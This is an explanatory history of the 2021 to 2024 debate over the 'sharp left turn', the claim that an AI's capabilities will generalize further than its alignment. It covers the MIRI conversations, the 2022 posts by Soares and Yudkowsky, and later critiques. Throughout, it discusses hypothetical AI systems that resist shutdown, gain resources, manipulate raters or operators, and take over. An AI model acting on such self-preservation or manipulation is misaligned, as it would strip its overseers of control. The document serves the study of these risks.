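# The public debate over the sharp left turn, 2021 to 2024: the exchanges and the cruxes they surfaced

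## The people, the forums and the terms

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), in which a system's capabilities generalize to many new domains but the alignment it showed earlier does not. People argued about it because, if the prediction is right, developers can infer little about more powerful systems from the good behavior of earlier ones, and most alignment research does not address the hardest part of the problem.

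Alignment here means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend. The name "sharp left turn" dates from June 2022, when Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, used it for a danger that he thought almost nobody was working on. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The idea is older than the name. Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, had made the same point earlier that month, and MIRI's researchers had already argued about it with colleagues elsewhere in the autumn of 2021. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

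### Training, generalization and distribution shift

Developers do not write the behavior of a modern AI model by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and they choose a loss, a number that is low when the network's output is good. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. If θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss, each step replaces θ with

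θ − η∇L(θ)

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice developers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time. This is stochastic gradient descent, and the abbreviation SGD turns up throughout the debate. The loss depends only on what the network puts out. Any internal machinery that yields good outputs will do, and the developers may not know which machinery they have got.

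Generalization means that a model keeps a trained ability or disposition in situations unlike those of its training. Suppose a telephone company trains a model to answer customers' questions about their bills, adjusting it towards answers that human raters score well. If the model also handles bills it never saw in training, it has generalized. A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. The model would face one if the company had it negotiate contracts with suppliers, a new job in which nobody rates its work.

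The model will probably still be good at reading documents and writing clearly after the move. Its helpfulness is less certain, because two different dispositions would have earned the same scores. A model disposed to solve the customer's problem gives correct answers about bills, and so does a model disposed to produce whatever a rater will approve, as long as the raters can check a bill. The two behave differently in the new job, and the company cannot tell from the old scores which one it has.

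Failures of this ordinary kind do occur. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's alignment with an extra stage of training on documents. The training changed the model's behavior on tests that closely resembled the documents. On more realistic tests, in which the model chatted with users or acted as an agent, it made little difference whether the documents had shown aligned or misaligned conduct. This shows that a disposition can seem firm on tests close to its training data and disappear on tests that are only somewhat different. It is not a sharp left turn, because no leap in capability was involved and the effects of the misaligned documents faded along with those of the aligned ones.

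*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a tutorial on the alignment problem, uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from the training domain to one in which the AI could take over. This much larger shift is the one that matters for the sharp left turn. Developers cannot test safety in the second domain, because a failed test would be the disaster, so they have to predict how the system's values will generalize. Much of the debate is about what could justify such a prediction.

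### Optimizers and inclusive genetic fitness

Many participants looked to human evolution for evidence. To compare evolution with AI training they needed words that cover both.

In this debate, an optimizer is any process that searches for things that do well by some measure. The outer optimizer is the process that shapes a system, such as natural selection for animals or gradient descent for neural networks. An inner optimizer is a process inside the resulting system that itself searches or learns. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes evolution as the outer optimizer that built a much faster inner one, the learning that each human brain does in its lifetime, but he disputes what follows from this. Some writers, including Cannell (2023) in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, call an inner optimizer a "mesa-optimizer".

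An inner optimizer doesn't have to aim at the measure the outer optimizer used to select it. If the telephone company's model came to plan its answers several steps ahead, that planning would be an inner optimizer, and it might aim at the raters' approval even though the company wanted solved problems.

The measure usually ascribed to evolution is inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. An offspring carries half of a parent's genes, and a full sister's offspring carries a quarter of them on average. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more gains by this measure, because three quarters is more than one half. Natural selection has no intentions, so calling fitness evolution's "goal" is a figure of speech. Participants in the debate also disputed how far an argument about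 AI can rely on it.

### Control, speed and disagreement

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct, change or shut it down. It is a separate requirement because some aims, such as staying on and gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a system that plans to close as many complaints as possible will close fewer if someone switches it off at noon, so staying on helps it reach its goal. These aims are usually called convergent instrumental subgoals, and a corrigible system gives way to its operators in spite of them.

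In these texts, "consequentialism" means choosing actions by searching for those that lead to a given outcome, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. MIRI's index of the 2021 conversations includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Participants in those conversations also often discussed the pivotal act, a single action that would stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI.

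Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, developers scale up existing technology, and its impact grows gradually and predictably over years. In a hard takeoff, AGI comes as a surprise and very quickly gains capabilities that could save or destroy the world. People often conflated takeoff speed with the sharp left turn. The two are related, since a slow takeoff leaves more time to notice that alignment is failing, but alignment could also decay slowly or hold through a sudden jump in capabilities.

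The participants called the disagreements worth finding "cruxes". A crux is a point that would change a person's mind on the main question if they changed their mind about it. Suppose an engineer at the telephone company opposes the model's new job because she expects it to cheat when nobody is checking. If a year of spot checks without any cheating would change her mind about the job, then whether the model cheats is her crux. If she would still object, perhaps because of the cost, arguing about cheating would not settle the disagreement.

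### The forums

Nearly all of this writing appeared on three linked websites rather than in academic journals. A good part of the debate took place on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about rationality that has long had AI as one of its main subjects. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky, one of the disputants, founded the site in March 2009 with his contributions to Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main author was Robin Hanson.

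The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment researchers. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where Pope's carried a notice that it might contain more technical jargon than usual. Readers vote separately on each site. LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists Soares's post at 281 points, while the Forum's page of the same name lists it at 74. Scores show readers' approval but not always their interest. Cannell's post had 29 points on LessWrong but 90 comments, the most comments of any post on that page.

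The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. MIRI posted its 2021 conversations there and on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and its own blog.

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their 2021 discussion in private on the chat service Discord, with Soares as moderator, and MIRI later published the logs with very light editing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series, and he also helped Soares with the 2022 post that named the sharp left turn.

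### The participants

Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, were the main proponents of the claim. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute and written about the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades.

Most of the people who argued with them in 2021 and 2022 worked on AI safety for a living and took the danger seriously. MIRI's introduction to the conversations lists Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London; Richard Ngo at OpenAI, which he had joined by the time the logs were published; and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded in 2021. Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also took part. Christiano later published a reply to *AGI Ruin*, and Bensinger (2022) shared it with MIRI's readers in *July 2022 Newsletter*. That same month, Soares (2022) discussed other people's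 research proposals, including Christiano's, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*.

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a two-part analysis of the claim with colleagues there. Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar co-wrote both parts, Mary Phuong the first and Shah the second. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. He had sent Soares drafts from his blog, Cold Takes, and Soares replied that they left out a key difficulty. Karnofsky summarized the exchange that followed on the messaging service Slack in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

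From 2023 the authors were a more mixed group, and fewer of them worked for the large laboratories or for MIRI. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wrote a post that won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Two critical replies came out within days of each other in October 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer with a long-running newsletter on AI, wrote one of them, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023). Jan Kulveit, who led a research group on alignment and complex systems at Charles University in Prague, wrote the other.

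Jacob Cannell and Kaj Sotala posted on LessWrong as individuals rather than for an institution. Sotala, a Finnish writer, had earlier researched AI risk for a nonprofit. Katja Grace led AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course and effects of AI.

Millidge (2024) argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Beren Millidge's CV lists him as head of research at Conjecture, a London alignment startup, until May 2023, and then briefly as one of four co-founders of Apollo Research. In July 2023 he became chief scientist of Zyphra, an AI company he had also co-founded, and he still held that post when he wrote the piece.

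The last of the group is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training. As a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California, he studied the brain for what it might teach about safe AGI. Byrnes (2025) reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, and his list of posts to answer included posts by Soares, Pope, Millidge, Sotala, Cannell and Grace.

### The exchanges in order

Some of the 2021 conversations were published months after they took place. Ngo set down his position on 25 September 2021, but *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo, 2021) did not appear on MIRI's blog until 14 December. The closing log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), records a discussion from 6 to 14 November 2021 and appeared on the blog on 2 March 2022.

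| Date | Participants | Exchange or post |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Shah and others | The MIRI conversations, published from November 2021 to March 2022 |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky | *AGI Ruin* |
| 15 June 2022 | Soares | *A central AI alignment problem*, which names the sharp left turn |
| June 2022 | Christiano | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* |
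| 12 July 2022 | Soares | *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* |
| 12 August 2022 | Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong | *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, part 1 |
| October 2022 | Soares | *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* |
| 25 November 2022 | Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Shah | *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, part 2 |
| Late 2022 | Soares and Karnofsky | Slack exchange, with a summary published in March 2023 |
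| 11 April 2023 | Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| 5 October 2023 | Mowshowitz | Reply to Pope |
| 9 October 2023 | Kulveit | *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, also a reply to Pope |
| 12 October 2023 | Cannell | *Evolution Solved Alignment* |
| Late 2023 | Sotala | *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* |
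| April 2024 | Grace | *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* |
| 15 May 2024 | Millidge | *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* |
| 28 January 2025 | Byrnes | *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate |

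## The 2021 MIRI conversations on alignment difficulty

In November 2021 Yudkowsky told Shah that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Soares named this idea the sharp left turn seven months later. The conversations that led up to the remark began with the question of whether an AI can do valuable science without being a dangerous planner. That question bears on the sharp left turn because, if developers can get powerful work out of systems that do not plan against them, they will have capable helpers before they have to rely on alignment surviving a leap in capabilities, and they may never have to rely on it.

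Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because he had tailored each one to the doubts of the person he was talking to. The logs are therefore not a full statement of his case.

### Science without a dangerous planner

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first conversation on 5 September 2021. Ngo agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looked very hard, but he was hopeful because he thought AIs would be doing most of the work by then. Yudkowsky expected much less time. He thought that even if things went well, a few actors would have AGI for only three months to two years before others could build one that destroyed the world, and somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act in that time. His example was an AI that builds self-replicating nanosystems and uses them to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He didn't plan to do this, but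 used the example to show how powerful an act would need to be.

Ngo suggested a different act: use AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than nanotechnology, since such a system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this point a crux for him. He distinguished understanding the world from acting on it, and thought that a system trained mainly to predict could far exceed humans at understanding while having few goals of its own. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very "agentic". He argued that humans seek power largely because they evolved in conditions that rewarded it, and that nobody has to train a scientific AI in such conditions.

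Yudkowsky replied with a comparison he used throughout the debate. He said developers cannot make a system that drives red cars very well but not blue ones just by never training it on blue cars, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought the same was true of proving theorems, designing machines and manipulating people, and he expected anyone who did not know what these tasks share to overestimate how easy it is to build a system that can do the first but not the others. Ngo agreed that this bias exists but thought there was also an opposite one, in which people who do not know how human abilities work tend to group them because they occur together in humans.

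Ngo and Yudkowsky partly agreed about where the danger begins. Yudkowsky allowed that a "shallow" system, which combines a vast store of memorized patterns with a deep search, might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, without becoming dangerous. Science worried him more. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to judge a scientific result. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means searching for actions whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky granted that this restriction would really reduce the danger, but he objected that nobody could save the world with such an AI.

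Ngo also hoped that a system might lack abilities its training had never required. An agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a month because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that he recalled had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. A tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo, and one case doesn't prove much. But the example shows that abilities sometimes extend well past the range of the training, which makes it hard to rely on limits of this kind.

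### The danger in the search

On 8 September Ngo asked what made planning so hard to contain. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in any strong search for actions that work, however the system carries it out. A cat can catch a mouse from many starting positions, so something in the cat, or in the evolution and learning that shaped it, must be selecting movements that end with a caught mouse. He then asked Ngo to imagine a time machine, with no mind or desires, that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. Those actions would still include killing its builders if that led to more paperclips, because the link between their deaths and the number of paperclips is a fact about the world. Any sufficiently strong search would find the same link.

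Ngo tried to separate planning from acting by imagining a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations, leaving people to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be noticeably safer, if anyone could build it, but he argued that someone could describe the real situation as the hypothetical one and would then have the dangerous planner, with no change to its internals. Ngo then asked whether training could make a system spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would execute the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if a system designs nanotechnology, even 1 percent of its effort spent on how to kill the operators is lethal.

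Yudkowsky also gave Ngo a reason to expect gradient descent to produce a general search, even though a collection of narrow tricks might score as well. He argued that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that training will usually find patterns that work across all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. In his example, human evolution, natural selection favored skill at chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains also enabled people to build nuclear power plants, which had never contributed to anyone's fitness.

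Ngo had already named a difference that weakens this comparison. The genome can hold very little knowledge, so every human has to relearn what their parents knew. This favors general learning ability in humans, but neural networks are under no such pressure. Yudkowsky agreed that the genome's limited capacity helps explain why humans generalize so well, but he did not think the lack of a similar limit would keep AI narrow for long.

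After the second conversation, Soares wrote notes comparing a successful plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target. The plan must include ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. In this analogy, operators who shut the AI down are like fog, and operators who change its goal are like a mirror. A corrigible system would therefore have to correct for every disturbance except shutdown and goal changes by its operators.

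Soares connected this with the idea of coherence. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. Training for effective plans removes such losses, and a plan without them looks as if it served one consistent preference. Nothing in the argument determines which preference that is. (He also described effective planning as an "attractor" for training, an idea that became prominent in 2022.)

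In the same notes, Soares expected a "phase shift" once AI systems could make deep enough plans, and he thought the real alignment problems would come after it. He suspected that others, perhaps including Ngo, thought this shift was unlikely and hoped to get enough useful work from systems that memorize shallow patterns.

By the end Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that safe designs are possible in principle. Yudkowsky corrected several summaries of his view to say that people could build a safe planner, but that one would not come about by default and there would be too little time to learn how. They also agreed that existing AI could beat humans at many tasks without a general search. They did not settle how far above human level this could continue, or whether it would continue far enough to matter. Yudkowsky put some of the trouble somewhere near the gap between an ordinary mind and Einstein's.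 He was not sure he could explain how he knew that a narrow nanoengineer was unlikely, and said people might need "homework exercises" to see it. The step from the claim that strong search is dangerous to the claim that developers will get it first therefore depended mostly on the comparison with evolution and on an intuition he had trouble conveying.

### Ngo's counter-case

After spending most of these conversations asking questions, Ngo set out his own view in a write-up of 25 September. He began by noting that AI programs had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structures while remaining useless at almost everything else. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he had no trouble with an AI proving the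 Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, only with one designing nanomachinery. Both men therefore allowed for AI that outdoes people at mathematics, so success there does not favor either view.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would get from narrow skill to general intelligence. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between the two. He argued that to memorize more patterns from the real world, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and so gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared, which makes the models' success weaker evidence for his own view. Yudkowsky accepted the point about abstraction but denied that it showed GPT-like systems would keep learning deeper patterns until they matched humans, since earlier designs had also stopped short of those patterns.

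Ngo had an alternative explanation for the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is the obvious evidence for a sharp change. The two species separated recently and have similar brains, so he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributed the difference to humans' larger brains, a set of small adaptations for learning from others, such as infants' attention to speech, and a rich culture to grow up in. On this account, chimpanzees are fairly intelligent, but their intelligence has not been directed at technology. AI systems learn from human culture from the start of training, so he argued that they will not get a sudden gain from it later. The implication he drew for safety was that an AI trained only to answer questions, and able to do so at human level, would have about as much difficulty acting effectively in the world as chimpanzees have learning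 science.

Two other participants found weak points. Beth Barnes thought that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Shulman, who elsewhere sided with Christiano on gradual progress, noted that culture is not the only thing that can turn a small improvement into a large one. Long chains of reasoning do it too. If each step succeeds with probability 1 − e, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

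(1 − e)ⁿ

A system that attempts a 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time if its error rate per step is 1 percent, and about 90 percent of the time if the rate is 0.1 percent. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill could therefore look like a jump in what the system can do. Shulman's point weakens the argument that gradual training will have gradual effects, but it does not show that alignment would fail at such a jump.

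Ngo then compared the dangers of different kinds of future training. He worried little about training AIs to predict text and video, or about rewarding agents for bounded tasks. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to agents rewarded for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He thought these were a long way off, because real-world feedback over long periods is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky thought that building harder environments would be easy compared with building AIs able to master them. He also thought that any safety in the bounded tasks came from their being bounded, not from the human feedback.

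At the end of the document, Ngo conceded that he had begun the debate too optimistic about governments cooperating to control dangerous AI, given how much effort it would take. He raised his estimate of the risk, even though he found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. Those arguments were the closest to the later sharp left turn, and they moved him least. In a comment in the final log of Shah and Yudkowsky, he judged that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about coordination.

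### Consequentialism as an abstraction

Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed Ngo's doubt about consequentialism in a separate conversation on 14 September. They started from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which he had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted a powerful abstraction too much and had neglected how messy it becomes when applied to the real world. He saw the same mistake in Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism. In both cases, Yudkowsky predicted a dramatic move from a little of some property to a great deal of it, with hardly any time for people to learn and prepare.

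Yudkowsky had conceded part of this a few days earlier, when he said that capabilities had scaled a great deal without self-improvement. According to a reader's summary on the personal wiki Issawiki, Yudkowsky believed his argument was correct but about a different subject, because Hanson's position had failed for a more ordinary reason than the one Yudkowsky was arguing about. Ngo instead believed the abstraction itself had been less reliable than Yudkowsky thought.

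Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism had predicted in advance. The two continued this discussion in public comments, which MIRI reprinted at the start of the log of Shah and Yudkowsky's conversation. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity could predict the existence of Neptune because it is a claim about the world, whereas probability theory is a tool for reasoning, and nobody rejects it for not making such predictions. He thought the proper question was how we know that a real system will resemble the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which an adherent can fit to many events afterwards. If Yudkowsky could not explain the whole idea, Ngo argued, an impressive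 prediction would at least show that it was more than a suggestive metaphor.

Ngo's request for predictions applies to the claim that mattered in this debate, which was that training will produce systems that behave like consequentialists, early and by default. Yudkowsky is right that a piece of mathematics does not need an experimental record, but this is a claim about neural networks.

Yudkowsky said he expected not to see an AI that can copy a strawberry before the end of the world. Such an AI would count against his view, but as long as none exists, his view and Ngo's fit the evidence equally well.

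Soares, again moderating, proposed two cruxes: whether AI without "scary" planning could end the period of danger, and whether there would be a long period of such AI from which people could learn how to align the scary kind. According to the same summary of the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky answered no to the first. He would also have been surprised by a long safe period, although he knew of no single principle that ruled out five years of rapid economic growth before the danger came. Ngo leaned towards yes on both. Yudkowsky and Ngo left the conversation with a clearer idea of what they disagreed about, but neither had persuaded the other about whether the abstraction was reliable.

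The dispute over takeoff speed matters for the second of these cruxes. Christiano's soft takeoff would give developers a chance to see alignment fail while the failures were still small. In a log on the EA Forum, he told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman agreed with Christiano, citing data that AI Impacts had collected on past technologies, in which large jumps were rare and nuclear weapons were an extreme case. Yudkowsky conceded in a later log with Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. These points about measured performance make a sudden leap in capabilities less likely, but a system's aims could still change abruptly while its scores rose smoothly.

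### Why alignment might generalize less readily

Shah accepted much more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo had. In his logged conversation with Yudkowsky, he agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is the frightening part, and that developers will build systems capable of it. He was still more hopeful than Yudkowsky, for three reasons. He thought some methods would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, perhaps above the level needed for a pivotal act, even if they didn't solve it. He also thought the systems' planning might be aimed at good enough goals without much work, and he expected some coordination against the riskiest uses.

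Yudkowsky complained that optimists stay abstract, so that "AI that helps with alignment" can mean something powerful in one sentence and something safe in the next. Shah responded that an AI assistant could, for example, label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI behave badly. Yudkowsky had always assumed that people would try such things. He said that better tools for looking inside a system would give stronger evidence that it was planning to kill us, but no way to stop it. Shah concluded that the usefulness of such assistants was not the real crux.

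They made more progress with an imagined system based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules. In this scenario, its developers scale it up and train it on every video game, huge amounts of text and images, and simple tasks with robots. In Yudkowsky's story, its planning crosses one threshold and its ability to unify what it knows crosses another. It comes to understand that people produce the text it reads and begins to make plans that manipulate them. Shah could accept this sequence, though not its speed, but he wanted to know why the system would have a bad goal.

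Shah and Yudkowsky then added a stage of training in which the AI drafts replies to emails and other messages, and users rate the replies. At this stage the system is still too weak to do harm with anything it writes, and Yudkowsky called such settings "weak-safe" domains. He argued that a pivotal act lies far outside them, and that by the time the AI could perform one, its thoughts would also be unlike those the ratings had shaped. He added that some things do generalize that far, since humans went from the savannah to the vacuum of space, but he expected the optimization to generalize and not the corrigibility. Shah saw no particular reason to expect the training to carry over safely, but also no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't. He also turned the comparison with cars around, saying that Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving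 red ones, and asked why good conduct shouldn't carry over if skill does.

Yudkowsky answered in part that corrigibility conflicts with effective planning, drawing on MIRI's attempts to describe a corrigible agent mathematically. An agent that maximizes expected utility assigns a number to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average. MIRI's researchers and their workshop guests had looked for a version of such an agent that would let its operators shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do it. Soares recalled that they had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial, and had failed. Their failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that it is impossible. Shah also doubted that a real AGI would have to be coherent enough for the conflict to arise.

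Shah offered a possible counterexample, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL agent does not know which reward function R describes what the human wants, and it learns from observations o of the human's behavior:

P(R | o) ∝ P(o | R) P(R)

Here P(R) is the agent's initial belief about the reward, and P(o | R) is its model of how a person with those wishes would behave. While the agent is uncertain about the reward, it has good reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky pointed out that this caution ends once the agent has learned enough. If P(o | R) is wrong, the agent may settle confidently on the wrong goal, after which it will no longer accept correction. Shah agreed that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down. He weakened his claim to say only that learning what is good is compatible with maximizing expected utility, which everyone accepted.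 Soares described the unsolved part as "aiming the powerful optimizer".

Soares also explained why he expected skill to carry over better than good conduct. He argued that ways of thinking that help in many domains are latent in the problems themselves, so training constantly rewards them. The values people want an AI to pursue are not in the problems, have no simple boundary, and are further removed from what the training measures. Shah replied that a lot of human values are latent in Internet text, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from them. His reply is strongest for language models, which learn from a great many human judgments about conduct. But a system can learn to predict those judgments without being motivated by them, and Shah listed this among the reasons alignment is hard.

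On 13 November Shah and Yudkowsky returned to the question of why an AI system would have a misaligned goal. Shah felt that the answers he was getting were circular, because they explained how a system that already had such a goal would come to kill people. He listed some arguments that he understood but did not endorse, including that small errors in human feedback could be fatal, and that humans, the one known example of general intelligence, did not end up aiming for what evolution selected them for.

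Yudkowsky ran out of energy before he could answer, but later added a reply because he did not want the series to end there. Part of the reply comes close to defining the sharp left turn. He argued that outer optimization produces an inner planner whose aims happen to agree with the outer objective in the training environment and at that level of ability. When the planner becomes powerful enough to work far outside that environment, its planning generalizes much further than the agreement does. For example, evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but they built Moon rockets without caring much about it.

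In the rest of the reply, Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect match between the AI's aim and the training signal would be fatal. People who rate events or stories make systematic errors, such as treating losses differently from equal gains. An AI that learned exactly what produces their ratings would also learn those errors, and would count successful manipulation of the raters as success.

Both parts of this answer were already on Shah's list, and the log contains no response from him. The two had identified the arguments that mattered to the question but had not settled how strong they were. Shah usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that people were almost certain to die if they left one unsolved. Yudkowsky thought that people reason this way about rockets before the first few explode, and that most surprises are bad when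 the forces involved are large. Shah suggested that their underlying disagreement might be about what people can learn from weaker systems. Everyone accepted that the first uncontrollable superintelligence allows no second attempt. Yudkowsky's confidence is easier to understand if experiments on controllable systems also reveal almost nothing about that superintelligence, but Shah mostly rejected this premise.

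MIRI closed the series in March 2022 with a public question thread and announced a further conversation between Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The transcript came out in 2023 as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. They discussed Shah's unanswered question about how hard it is to give an AGI the right goals and Ngo's unanswered question about when AI systems behave like consequentialists.

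## The 2022 statement of the sharp left turn

In his last reply to Shah, Yudkowsky said that an AI's planning would generalize much further than its agreement with the training objective. This became a public claim in June 2022. On 5 June Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Ten days later Soares published the post that named the claim the "sharp left turn". Yudkowsky called his own post a "poorly organized list of individual rants", and Soares, who had cut his out of a longer draft, thought it only better than nothing. Later critics still responded to these two posts, so it matters exactly what the two men claimed and how much of it they argued for.

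### The claim

Soares expected that some team would eventually build an AI that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. He thought it would probably not need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He expected its alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as its capabilities leapt ahead, revealing that the alignment had been shallow all along.

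Yudkowsky's version was that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". The condition matters because neither he nor Soares was saying that alignment trails behind capabilities in ordinary models. Soares expected AIs to keep improving on tests of alignment until the turn came.

They also set a low bar for alignment. Yudkowsky would have accepted an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares adopted the same standard. They were therefore predicting a disaster rather than small departures from what developers want. But neither thought the problem was unsolvable. Yudkowsky thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Soares compared alignment to other scientific fields that humanity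 has mastered. He was pessimistic because he thought almost nobody was working on the hard part.

Soares thought that aiming an AGI at anything at all was harder than choosing the target. He illustrated this with Yudkowsky's strawberry problem: get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability. If the AI copies the strawberry instead of doing something else, its developers can direct it, and if it then stops, it is probably corrigible. Soares placed the sharp left turn slightly "upstream" of both requirements, because it would destroy whatever direction and corrigibility the developers had achieved. One commenter objected that the strawberry problem may be harder than the task people face. The commenter argued that even a well-aligned AI might refuse to stand idle while people were dying, and that many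 people care about dogs but there is no known example of a mind whose main wish is to copy a strawberry.

### The argument in steps

Neither post sets the argument out in order. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same general skills of forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work.
2. Experience corrects false beliefs and bad plans wherever the AI goes, but it does not correct a goal that differs from the intended one.
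3. Training therefore draws AIs towards general capability from many starting points, while leaving open what they will use it for.
4. A capable AI with almost any goal has reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources, and these reasons work against the constraints its developers trained into it.
5. At some point an AI will become capable enough to work far outside its training, in domains where it can reshape the world.
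6. When that happens, its capabilities will hold up and its alignment will fail.

The idea of shared skills extends Yudkowsky's earlier argument about red and blue cars to thinking in general. Soares compared these skills to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain countless cases, such as what happens when four people pool their apples and divide them. Yudkowsky wrote of a relatively simple "core structure" that explains why general intelligence exists, rather than just many unrelated tricks. If there is such a core, training on varied tasks will keep pushing a network towards it.

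Yudkowsky said that reality "hits back" to describe how beliefs differ from goals. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, which raise its loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. It also corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs. But it does not correct a wrong goal as long as that goal produces the same behavior as the right one in every situation the training covers.

Neither post contains a formula, but the rule for maximizing expected utility, written out, makes the difference exact:

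a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the agent's estimate of how likely outcome o is after action a, and U(o) is the value it puts on o. Anything the agent observes, in training or afterwards, can reveal errors in P but not in U, because U is not a belief about anything. Developers can penalize a bad U only through actions that they see and recognize as bad. Byrnes later restated the point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, saying that an agent can get unlimited ground truth from the universe about which ideas are true and which plans work, but none about what is good.

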